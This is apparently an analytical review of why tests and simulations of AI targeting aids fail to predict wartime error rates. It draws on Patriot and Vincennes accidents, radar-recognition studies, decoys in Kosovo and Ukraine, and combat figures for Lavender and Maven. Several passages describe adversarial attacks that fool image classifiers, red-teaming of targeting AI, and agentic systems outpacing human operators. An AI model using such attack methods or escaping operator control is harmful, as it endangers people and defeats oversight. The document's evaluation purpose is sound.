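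In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of relying on Patriot's automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley's own claim is narrower and more useful for judging simulations. He thinks specialists can predict the kinds of error that people and automated systems will make, but are very poor at predicting when or how often those errors will occur.

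His review of Patriot's history also explains how a test can miss errors even when real soldiers take part:

- Testers concentrated on hardware and software, and often measured the operators' part with questionnaires. Operators new to a system may not know enough to spot what is wrong with it.
- Units often arrived at tests badly trained. If they performed poorly, nobody could tell whether the system or the training was to blame.
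- Organisers sometimes rewrote the script to avoid what the crews couldn't do, which removed the situations most likely to cause mistakes.
- Developers had to produce a plan to fix faulty equipment, but the Army's evaluators had no power to demand one for faulty training.

Hawley saw these problems again after the war, when the Army tested new software meant to fix Patriot's faults. Crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and conditions like those of 2003 were "all-too-frequent". This is unusually direct evidence that a realistic test can reproduce the types of error seen in combat. Hawley gives no error rates from the test, so it doesn't show that the rates match.

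### Was it the crews, the software or the way the Army bought it?

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch. The strongest evidence for blaming the crews is that one battery checked its data and did not fire on the second F/A-18, though that crew had more time. The crew that fired on the Tornado followed its training and the rules of engagement, and Central Command eventually decided against disciplining anyone over the F/A-18.

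The software was at fault in both cases. Its rules for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and it displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Better software alone might have prevented both losses. A working transponder might also have saved the Tornado, and a clearer order might have saved the F/A-18.

Ding puts more weight on how the Army acquired the system. In a waterfall process, developers fix the requirements at the start and users try the product near the end, when major changes cost too much. This explains why known faults remained for years, which crew error does not. It explains less about the false tracks, which Ding accepts would have been hard to discover during development, and it doesn't account for the missing codes or the flight routes planned without regard to where the Patriots were.

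Ding's evidence that a different process is safer comes mainly from one success, the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Scheduling flights is much easier than classifying missiles in seconds. Hawley's account is more convincing because it connects the explanations. Developers added automation, the Army cut training and experience, and crews ended up supervising a machine they had learned not to question. Two accidents are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

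### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong decision

Giving people more control, as the Defense Science Board recommended for Patriot, doesn't always help. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The aircraft was climbing after take-off, and the ship's Aegis combat system showed this correctly, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

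The official investigation blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Ding gives more weight to the display, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times during a fight with Iranian speedboats. The computer may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting them. When they asked about the old number, they would have received data on a US Navy aircraft coming in to land. If so, the crew asked about the wrong aircraft without realising it and didn't knowingly overrule the system.

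Tests of Aegis had given crews little practice at this kind of confusion. Threats came from a predictable direction, and other aircraft left the area shortly before each simulated attack, whereas the airliner in the Strait of Hormuz stayed on its route. Crews in the tests could therefore guess what was coming and when.

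## Why might a test result fail to carry over to real operations?

A test result carries over only if the test included the conditions that cause errors in real use, in roughly the right proportions. The Aegis tests included no aircraft that stayed on their routes during an attack, and tests of recognition software can have similar gaps. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) found that accuracy fell from 97% to 23% when vehicles appeared in unfamiliar surroundings.

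### Realism in one respect doesn't make up for another

A simulated engagement has to imitate sensor images, the physics behind those images, the people, their organisation and the flow of data between them. It can imitate some of these very well and others badly.

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared two programs that simulate synthetic-aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes as an aircraft flies past. Both programs used the same 3D models of ten military vehicles, but different methods to calculate how radar waves bounce off them. A person would have had difficulty telling either program's images from real ones. However, a recogniser trained on one program's images correctly identified 80.6% of real vehicles, while one trained on the other's identified 86.4%. Simulated images can therefore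 look right to a person but lack details that the software needs.

Even with perfect images, a test can give the wrong error rate if its mix of vehicles differs from the mix in real operations. When Camus and colleagues trained a recogniser on both programs' images, it identified 87.9% of the real vehicles. It was right about 99% of the D7 bulldozers but only 76% of the T-72 tanks, and it labelled a fifth of the T-72s as T-62s. The same software would therefore score much higher on a test of mostly D7s than on one of mostly T-72s. Recognising a T-72 also doesn't establish whose it is, since Russia and Ukraine both use them.

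Good images also do not make people behave as they would in combat. Even in a flawless gunnery simulator, crew members know that nobody is shooting at them, and Rowland's work suggests that soldiers perform far worse under fire.

A test result may also fail to carry over because the test leaves out organisational problems. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked some of its codes and equipment. A simulated battery with all of them wouldn't have reproduced the loss, even with exact copies of the crew's screens and frightened, exhausted operators.

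Finally, data can arrive too late. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Defined Defence* that even a trustworthy AI component has no operational value if its output arrives after the decision it was meant to inform. A test that reads images from a local disk leaves out the radio link and any delay it adds. The delayed map in the Canadian checkpoint experiment showed how much such a delay can matter.

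### When reweighting works, and when it can't

An overall error rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how common each condition is:

expected error = sum over all conditions of (probability of the condition × error rate in that condition)

Distribution shift can change the probabilities, the error rates or both. Suppose testers measure how often crews with an aid fire on the friendly vehicles they meet:

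| Condition | Share of test encounters | Share of wartime encounters | Friendly vehicles fired on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear daylight | 80% | 30% | 1% |
| Dust | 15% | 30% | 4% |
| Night | 5% | 40% | 10% |

The test gives an overall rate of 1.9% (0.8 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 10%). With the wartime shares, the same calculation gives 5.5%. The rate is higher because crews meet more of the vehicles in the dark, though neither the crews nor the aid are any worse than in the test. An analyst who knows the wartime shares can correct the estimate by reweighting the results, as long as crews perform the same in each condition as they did in the test.

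Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty from conditions that the testers rarely included. If the test used 1,000 friendly vehicles, crews met only 50 of them at night and fired on 5, or 10%. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 22%. Since night now counts for 40% of the total, the corrected overall rate could be from about 3% to 10%, even if the other two rates are exact. Testers can avoid this problem by running a larger share of trials at night than a typical exercise does.

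Now suppose a fifth of the wartime encounters happen in towns, where nobody tested the aid, and the other conditions keep their relative shares. Those conditions contribute 0.8 × 5.5%, or 4.4%, so the overall rate is 4.4% plus a fifth of the unknown rate in towns. If crews fire on 1% of friendly vehicles in towns, the total is 4.6%. If they fire on half of them, it is 14.4%. The testers would have to test the aid in a town to find the rate there, because reweighting only uses the rates measured in daylight, dust or night.

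### How far accuracy falls on new images

A model's accuracy can fall sharply in settings unlike those it was trained on. Shaya trained a neural network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8% of the vehicles in other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in images from a factory, a city and woodland.

To find out why, Shaya blacked out the vehicles and retrained the network on the backgrounds. It still identified 75.6% of the vehicles in the familiar scenes but only 6.9% in the new ones, evidently because it had learned which background went with which vehicle. When Shaya blacked out the background instead, accuracy in the new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. The background had therefore reduced accuracy in new scenes, but it explains only part of the drop, because a network given only the vehicles still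 did far worse in new scenes than in familiar ones.

Military images have the same problem. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognisers on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99%. Shaya's network still scored 73% with the vehicles blacked out, when guessing would have scored 10%. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the civilian images that Shaya used, had also warned that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions can't show that recognition is solved.

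A change in viewing angle can also lower performance. With a fixed amount of training data, Shaya's networks averaged 57% when the radar's downward viewing angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training. The average fell to 39% at a gap of 30 degrees and to 26% at 45 degrees.

Other sensors show similar weaknesses. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), 3% of detections on one set of thermal images were false when the detector had trained on images from the same set, compared with 76% when it had trained on other sets.

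*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) took detectors trained on civilian images and tested them on 80 videos from military sites in France and Norway. The videos showed people, civilian vehicles and military vehicles such as T-62 and T-72 tanks. The detectors had only to find each object and label it "person" or "vehicle". The best one had an average precision of 29.3%, where 100% means finding every object, drawing a reasonably accurate box around it and raising no false alarms. Some of the lost score is trivial, since a detector could lose credit for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box.

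Training on simulated images can help, but the results depend on how closely the images match the vehicles in the test. Camus and colleagues cite an earlier method that trained on simulated radar images and reached almost 95% accuracy on real ones. The images' makers had used detailed information about the real vehicles to match them. In a slightly less favourable test, accuracy fell to 66%.

In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) report that making simulated images more varied often does more to help results carry over to real use than making them look more real. Adding even a few real images can also help a great deal. But they warn that more varied training images may still not cover the conditions of use, because nobody can anticipate every condition.

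All these experiments measure software alone, and none of them appears to use images from combat.

### Ivy Sting 2: learning to recognise wrecks

The US Army's Ivy Sting 2 exercise shows how easily training and testing can share the same surroundings. In the exercise, the 4th Infantry Division tried out a new command system at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 2025. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ivy Sting 2 was the first exercise in its series to include AI-aided target recognition.

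The U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a press briefing, describes a drone sending video to a cloud server, where software looked for tanks. A detection led to an artillery mission, but a person still looked at the target before anyone decided to fire. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said his team had spent the previous week training the software on "hulks", the old vehicles that soldiers use for target practice on the range. The software was looking for one target, and the team knew roughly where it was.

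When asked how effective the recognition was, Ellis gave no accuracy figure and called it a proof of concept. The test showed that data could travel from a drone to a model to a gun crew, but it provides almost no evidence about error rates in war. A wreck has no crew or warm engine and may have sat in the same patch of dirt for years. Shaya's results are from radar, but software that learns from video could also learn to associate a tank with its surroundings. The Army could check this with little effort by blacking out the wrecks in the video and seeing whether the software still reports a tank.

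The exercise also couldn't produce a false-hostile rate, because the software only had to find tanks, not distinguish friendly ones from enemy ones. Other conditions were also favourable, since the command posts stood side by side, the division controlled its own airspace, and most of the electronic opposition was planned for later exercises.

In 2026, the Army added some of what was missing. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes a larger exercise with electronic and cyber attacks and wider use of target recognition. Its goals included faster decisions and a lower mental load on soldiers. Neither exercise appears to have a published error rate.

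### Why confidence scores don't give a warning

At Ivy Sting 2, the software referred some detections to a person for a decision and marked others as high-confidence, though a person checked those too. The software's confidence won't necessarily fall when conditions become unfamiliar, though it would be useful if it did.

A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the labels it assigns with 90% confidence are correct. Developers check calibration on images whose contents they know, and it holds only for data like those images.

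A test result can fail to carry over just because the ratio of friendly to enemy forces changes. Suppose that in testing, a recogniser labels 100 tanks as hostile with 90% confidence, and 90 of them are hostile. If the ratio of friendly to enemy tanks were ten times higher in a war than in the test, the recogniser would give the same label and confidence score to 100 friendly tanks for every 90 enemy ones. Only 47% of those labels would be correct, but the recogniser would still display 90% confidence.

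An analyst who knew the new mix could correct those scores. But if the images themselves change, nobody knows how often the software will give a high score to a friend. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an experimental US Air Force recogniser that was right only about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was "confidently wrong", according to Military Times. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that developers had trained it to find a single missile seen at an angle, and it then had to find several seen from almost directly above.

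One reason is that many recognisers divide 100% of their confidence among the categories they know, with no category for "something else". Shaya tested a related problem by giving a network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but images of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. When tested on those ten, the network labelled 89.5% of the images as one of the 30 types. It identified only 9% correctly, compared with 22% when it had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications but reports no confidence scores, so we can't tell how confident the network was.

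Shaya suggests a warning that doesn't depend on the software's confidence. The system would compare each image's viewing angle, which is already known, with the angles in the training data, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The same check could work for other recorded conditions, such as the time of day, but it can't detect differences in conditions that nobody thought to measure.

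### Systems that choose their own sources and keep a memory

Testers can at least choose the inputs to a recogniser, whereas an agentic AI system selects which databases or sensors to consult as it works towards a goal in many steps, and may store what it finds. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

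Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a review for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British or from NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them:

| Assumption | How an agentic system can break it |
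| --- | --- |
| One test can stand for many similar cases | Similar requests lead to very different chains of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The system chooses its sources while running |
| Its connections stay fixed | It gains tools, databases or other agents after testing |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of stable behaviour | A small early difference alters every later step |
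| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory alters its behaviour without a software change |
| The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tested parts behave the same once combined | Agents act on one another's untested outputs |
| A person can follow and stop the system | It acts too fast or changes too much for the operator to keep up |

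The assumption about inputs can fail in one of the review's scenarios, where a system maintains a shared picture of the ships around a naval force. Suppose testers measure how losing an airborne radar affects the system's errors, and find that it mislabels 2% of neutral ships with the radar and 5% without it. But whenever the radar is off, the system uses reports from an allied navy instead. The testers can't tell whether the extra errors come from the missing radar or the allied reports, and those reports might not exist in a war.

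This also complicates reweighting, because the system's own choices now partly determine which conditions it meets. Testers could fix its sources in advance, but they would then be testing the system without an ability that will affect its performance in use.

The same scenario shows how test results can go out of date. When a new officer comes on duty, the system passes on its observations and earlier conclusions without marking which is which. Suppose it wrongly labels a given neutral ship hostile on 1% of watches and never removes the label. A test that covers one watch and starts with an empty memory would find an error rate of 1%, but a neutral ship that stayed in the area for 30 watches would have a 26% chance of being labeled hostile. Because the software version would not change, nothing would prompt a new test. A short test would also have missed Patriot's clock error, which built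 up over time in the same way.

Simpler aids can change after testing too. Joseph Welch, the official leading the Army's new command programme, said at the Ivy Sting 2 briefing that soldiers' responses to the software's recommendations are a form of training. If developers use those responses to update a recogniser, any error rate measured before the update applies to the older version.

Richard and colleagues infer these weaknesses from how the systems and tests work. They haven't shown experimentally that the tests give wrong answers, and classified programmes may already deal with some of the problems. The researchers also think testers can still support narrower claims, for example about a system with a limited role.

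### Do relative gains carry over?

One counterargument is that a simulation can get an aid's relative benefit right even if the absolute error rates it produces are wrong. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe research in which simulated tests of object detectors showed many of the same performance trends as real-world tests, but they add that this depends on how representative the simulation is.

The percentage reduction in errors measured in a test carries over to real operations if the aid reduces errors by the same proportion in every condition. For example, if it halves errors in daylight, dust, night and towns, it halves the total whatever the mix of those conditions. Soldiers also have to trust the aid as much in war as in the test, and those with the aid have to face the same mix of conditions as those without it.

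If the aid's effect varies between conditions, a change in the mix of conditions can be enough to erase the gain. In the example with daylight, dust and night, suppose crews without the aid fire on 2%, 5% and 8% of friendly vehicles, and crews with it fire on 1%, 4% and 10%. With the test's mix, the aid cuts the overall rate from 2.75% to 1.9%, a reduction of 31%. With the wartime mix, it raises the rate from 5.3% to 5.5%.

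When Liezenga and colleagues gave their best detector extra training on civilian drone images, its average precision rose from 18.7% to 25.8% on images taken from the air but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on images taken from the ground. Whether the extra training helps therefore depends on where the camera is, although differences in weather or landscape may account for some of the effect, since the aerial videos all came from France and the ground-level ones from Norway.

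The ranking of models can change too. Shaya compared two networks that both scored 99.1% on MSTAR and about 91% on the standard test with civilian vehicles. In new scenes, one was 6 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the dataset's official results ranked the same two types of network in the opposite order. Shaya concludes that the ranking depends on how developers train the networks.

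An army can look for this problem before a war by comparing crews with and without the aid separately in each condition. If the aid cuts errors by about half in every condition tested, a similar benefit in other conditions is plausible but not certain. If it halves errors by day but raises them by a quarter at night, as in the invented example, the army should report both results instead of an average.

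## How much of an enemy's deception can testing cover?

Tests can show how well an aid copes with tricks the testers thought of, but they can't give a reliable error rate against an enemy who is free to invent new ones. Ordinary changes in conditions, such as more fighting at night, don't depend on how well the aid works in the dark, but an enemy who learns that it fails in the dark will choose to attack at night.

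### Average, worst case and best response

Evaluators who rely on an average error rate assume that the aid's weaknesses don't affect how often each condition occurs, but an enemy can create more of the conditions that the aid handles worst.

Suppose an army tests two aids against three enemy tactics and counts engagement errors per 100 encounters. The last column gives the cost of each tactic to the enemy, measured in the same units:

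| Enemy tactic | Share of test scenarios | Errors with aid A | Errors with aid B | Cost to the enemy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deception | 80% | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Decoys | 15% | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Heavy camouflage | 5% | 40 | 9 | 5 |

Aid A averages fewer errors than aid B (4.5 against 5.5), but its worst case is much higher (40 against 9). The best-response error is the error rate under the tactic that gives the enemy the largest gain after costs. Against aid A that tactic is camouflage (40 − 5 = 35), so the best-response error is 40. Against aid B it is decoys (7 − 1 = 6), because camouflage costs more than it gains, so the best-response error is 7.

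If developers cut aid A's errors against camouflage from 40 to 8, the enemy would switch to decoys and the rate would be 6. Further work on camouflage would then achieve nothing until the developers also dealt with decoys.

Testers have to guess the enemy's costs, and the enemy needs time to discover what works. An aid's error rate may therefore start near the average and rise as the war goes on. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes a similar change in Ukraine's air defences. Ukraine's interceptor drones were working well in May 2026. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. The share of Russian drones that Ukraine shot down fell, so an interception rate measured in May would have been out of date within weeks.

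### Counting what the tests covered

Test coverage is the share of relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the tests include. The number of scenarios is a poor measure of coverage, because 10,000 scenarios could all be small variations on one daylight attack.

A better method is to list the factors that might matter and check which combinations the tests include. Suppose the factors are light (day or night), air (clear or dusty) and vehicle (tank or truck). There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

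- day, clear, tank
- day, dusty, truck
- night, clear, truck
- night, dusty, tank

If the aid fails only on trucks at night in dust, it will pass all four.

The reduction in tests grows quickly with more factors. Ten factors with three levels each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, but only 405 pairs of values (nine for each of the 45 pairs of factors). A single test covers 45 of those pairs, and about 15 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

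Those 15 tests would still miss most combinations of four or more factors, and so most failures that depend on them. Any four factors have 81 combinations, and 15 tests can include at most 15 of them. Running each test once also reveals little about error rates, since an aid that fails 10% of the time in every condition would pass all 15 tests about 21% of the time. And the method covers only the listed factors, while a clever deception may depend on one that nobody listed.

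There is good evidence that combinations of a few factors cause most failures in ordinary software. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST examined faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Single factors or pairs accounted for 70 to 97% of the failures, and none needed more than six factors. But covering every combination of six factors with three levels each takes at least 729 tests. These faults also arose without an opponent searching for rare combinations.

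Developers have also tried to measure coverage inside a neural network by counting how many of its neurons respond strongly to at least one test image. This count seems to be a poor guide to failures. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that designing tests to increase neuron coverage made the tests detect fewer defects and produced less natural images.

Richard and colleagues point out that testers must be able to divide up or limit the possible behaviours well enough for a sample to represent the whole, but don't need to list every behaviour in advance. They are writing about agentic systems, but the point applies equally to an inventive enemy.

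### Kosovo: 93 strikes and 26 wrecks

Wartime records are a weak check on simulated deception, because a decoy that fools a pilot may also fool the people who count what was hit. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days while the Serbs hid their vehicles and put out decoys. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) recalled that the number of decoys grew as the war went on.

Estimates of the damage differ enormously:

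| Source of the figure | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 (tanks only) | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 (tanks) | 6 | 27 |

Part of the gap comes from counting different things. A British minister explained (Hansard, 2000) that NATO's figure of 93 tanks and self-propelled guns includes damaged vehicles as well as destroyed ones. Investigators on the ground found 14 destroyed tanks and 12 destroyed self-propelled guns, 26 in total. The widely quoted contrast between 93 and 14 therefore compares damaged or destroyed vehicles of both types with destroyed tanks alone.

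Castle (1999) reports in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* that NATO examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. It accepted 26 strikes based on wrecks and 67 on other evidence, identified 19 as duplicates and 9 as decoys, and could not confirm the other 60.

Excluding duplicates, at least 9 of 162 strikes (6%) hit decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the rate would be 43%. Many of those 60 were probably misses or hits on real vehicles, but a simulation with any decoy rate from 6% to 43% would fit the record.

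Even the 67 accepted strikes are disputed. Validation required at least one source besides the pilot's report. In Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), John Barry of Newsweek wrote that 55% of all validated strikes, including those on other types of vehicle, had only one such source. In just over four in ten of those cases, that source was a flash seen by satellite, which shows that a bomb exploded but not what it hit. Stephen Aubin replied that for these strikes the second source was strong enough to remove all doubt.

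They also disagreed about why so few wrecks remained. Barry argued that the survey team had found no debris or drag marks, while Aubin said that the Serbs had one to three months to remove damaged vehicles. Rebecca Grant, who had worked on the analysis as an Air Force consultant, defended NATO's count in Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) and wrote that the Serbs had about a hundred heavy transporters.

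RAND's *Disjointed War* judged that the Serbs had few transporters that could haul wrecks away, and little reason to risk moving useless wrecks under air attack. It concluded that NATO probably destroyed few vehicles beyond the wrecks found on the ground. Yugoslavia's declared tank holdings fell by only nine, from 1,025 to 1,016, although the government had reasons to hide losses. RAND's conclusion is the more convincing, but NATO could still have damaged many more vehicles without destroying them.

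The dispute matters for simulations because, as Grant notes, Pentagon planners relied partly on models of how well aircraft attack ground forces. A model calibrated to 93 successes would produce a very different result from one calibrated to 26.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys on a large scale. In 2022, The Washington Post reported, citing a Ukrainian official, that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. A US diplomat said Russia had claimed to have hit more launchers than the United States had sent, while the Pentagon said all 16 were accounted for. The newspaper couldn't verify how many had survived.

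The steel company Metinvest makes decoy guns and radars. The head of its workshop told The Wall Street Journal (2023) that Russian forces had struck about half of the 250 it had supplied. The company told CNN that Russia had targeted "hundreds" (Bell, Tarasova and Bairin, *True to life but without the price tag*). Some attacks may have missed, which could explain part of why this figure is higher, but both figures come from a manufacturer with an interest in showing that its decoys work.

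Even an exact count of decoys struck wouldn't give an error rate without a count of the decoys that the Russians saw and correctly ignored. These reports also don't show that an AI aid made the mistakes.

Deception can also corrupt the data an army uses to check its own performance. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes Ukrainian teams who tend fake air-defence equipment after a strike so that the Russians think they hit something real. Suppose an army attacks 40 apparent launchers and never learns that 10 were decoys. Its records will show no attacks on decoys, when the true share is 25%. A simulation that left out decoys would also show none, so it would appear to match the war.

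Decoys make up a large part of what air defenders face. Russia launched 5,131 long-range drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40% were decoys (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports 5,059 drones for February 2026, about 37% of them in a group that was mostly decoys.

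The harm these decoys do depends on what the defender fires at them. According to Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a decoy costs less than $10,000, a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more, and a Ukrainian interceptor drone costs $2,500. Mistaking a decoy for an armed drone therefore wastes far more money when the defender fires a missile than when it fires an interceptor drone. A simulation that reports only the number of errors would not show this difference.

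Decoy makers now aim to deceive machines as well as people. In November 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported that Russian troops were setting out mannequins to distract drones that use machine vision. The same month, *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reported growing Chinese deliveries of inflatable equipment to Russia to lure Ukrainian drones. Neither report establishes how often the decoys fool the software. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, describes the effect on automated classifiers as his proposal, "not an observed result".

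### Do laboratory attacks work outdoors?

Researchers can reliably fool image classifiers in the laboratory by making small changes to an object's appearance. Some of these attacks also work outdoors. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered a road sign so that a classifier misclassified it in every laboratory image and in about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

Results against finished products are more mixed. Ningfei Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that published attacks worked every time against certain functions of commercial cars' sign-recognition systems, but success rates across the systems were much lower than earlier research suggested. A complete system may combine many images over time, so a brief mistake matters less.

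Military recognisers differ from both cases because they view objects from farther away and may combine several sensors. These differences could make them harder to fool, but using more sensors also gives an enemy more to attack. Electronic deception doesn't require an altered image, and Russia's decoy drones already imitate an armed drone's radar signature. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often any of these attacks causes a soldier with an AI aid to choose the wrong target.

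### Red teams with the power to say no

A red team is a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses before an enemy does. In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic proposes letting red teams block an AI targeting system from being fielded. At present, he writes, programme managers can acknowledge a red team's findings, call the risk acceptable and field the system anyway.

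Ruzic wants the teams to include data scientists, military planners, electronic warfare specialists and liaison officers from allied forces. Systems would have to pass tests with faulty or deceived sensors, poor communications, and equipment from NATO members, other partners and captured stocks. For example, a recogniser may have learned to treat every T-72 tank as an enemy, even one in friendly hands. Human users can also mistake allied equipment for the enemy's, as in the American attack on British vehicles in 1991.

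A red team with a veto needs a clear standard for using it, which Ruzic doesn't supply. Some trick will fool almost any recogniser, and a red team that is blamed for missed flaws but not for delays has reason to block everything. The army could set limits in advance, such as the largest acceptable share of friendly vehicles fired on under a given list of deceptions.

The main objection to this testing is that it takes too long. Ruzic answers that it takes a few weeks, while a serious friendly-fire incident would cause months of disruption. He offers no data on either delay, but the Air Force did stop Patriot units from firing without its permission after the second shootdown in 2003.

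Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a serious flaw is. Suppose ten battalions are already at war and a sound aid would cut friendly fire from 0.10 to 0.05 incidents per unit-day. Six weeks of testing would leave them without the aid for 420 unit-days and allow 21 extra incidents. But if the aid has a flaw that the enemy uses to raise the rate to 0.30 for 30 days before commanders withdraw it, fielding the aid would cause 60 more incidents than going without it. If the red team is certain to find such a flaw, testing first prevents more incidents on average than it causes when the chance of a flaw is above about 26%. Before a war starts, the delay causes no extra incidents, which is a good reason to test then.

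### What it means when a red team finds nothing

When a red team finds no flaw, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the team finds flaws that exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an aid has a serious flaw. If the team finds such flaws 80% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to 17% (0.10/0.60). If it finds them only 20% of the time, finding none lowers the chance only to 44% (0.40/0.90).

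An army can estimate how well a test team finds flaws by secretly planting some and counting how many the team detects. The estimate will probably be too high for unknown flaws, because whoever planted the test flaws had to think of them first.

Using two separate teams also helps testers estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. A method that biologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of about 20 (10 × 8 ÷ 4). The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. If both teams tend to look in the same places, they will have more flaws in common and the estimate will be too low.

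The number of failed attacks is much less informative. The rule of three assumes independent trials that represent the conditions of use, but a thousand attempts based on one idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. An enemy who captures a working aid could also try far more ideas on it than a red team has time for.

If 30 of a red team's 100 attacks fool the aid, the 30% measures how well those attacks worked. An army cannot use it as a wartime error rate, because it does not measure how often an enemy would use such attacks.

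## What has combat use revealed about the error rates of AI targeting aids?

Armies have used AI targeting aids in several wars, but nobody appears to have published a rate of wrong strikes that an analyst could compare with a simulation. The public figures measure narrower things, such as whether software recognised a tank or whether a drone hit the target its pilot chose:

| Aid | Reported figure | Who counted | What counted as an error | What is missing |
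| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lavender (Israel) | 10% of people marked | Israeli intelligence staff | Marking someone who wasn't a militant | How staff established the truth |
| Maven, first version (US) | Under 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain | Not public | Failing to detect objects correctly | Number and type of images |
| Maven, 2024 | About 60% of tanks identified | US Army | Failing to identify a tank | Results for soldiers using Maven |
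| AI-guided drones (Ukraine) | 70–80% of attacks succeed | Not public | Missing the chosen target | Whether the target was the right one |

### Lavender's 10%

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported the Lavender figure in +972 Magazine in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. About two weeks into the war in Gaza, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked as militants and judged about 90% of the identifications correct. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists, which at their peak named as many as 37,000 people. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 weren't militants.

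The 10% is the share of marked people who were marked by mistake, not the false-hostile rate, which is the share of civilians who were marked. If Lavender screened all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, 3,700 mistakes would mean it marked less than 0.2% of civilians. Even at that low rate, one in ten marked people could be a civilian because civilians far outnumbered militants.

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the figure. If staff had checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95% interval would be about 7% to 14%. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the army knows how the staff decided who was a militant. If they relied on the same phone and messaging data as Lavender, they would have repeated some of its mistakes and counted them as correct identifications.

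The officers also told Abraham that the number of people marked depended on how strictly the army defined a militant. A looser definition adds weaker cases, so the result of an early check may not apply to later lists. The 10% figure also does not measure wrongful deaths, because a strike on a correctly identified militant at home can kill his family without adding to the error rate. Officers could prevent some wrongful strikes by rejecting names beforehand, though they described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

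The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It doesn't appear to have published an error rate of its own.

### How accurate is Maven?

The US military began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now combines many kinds of intelligence in one program and can suggest targets and weapons. More than 100,000 people in the US military were using it by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

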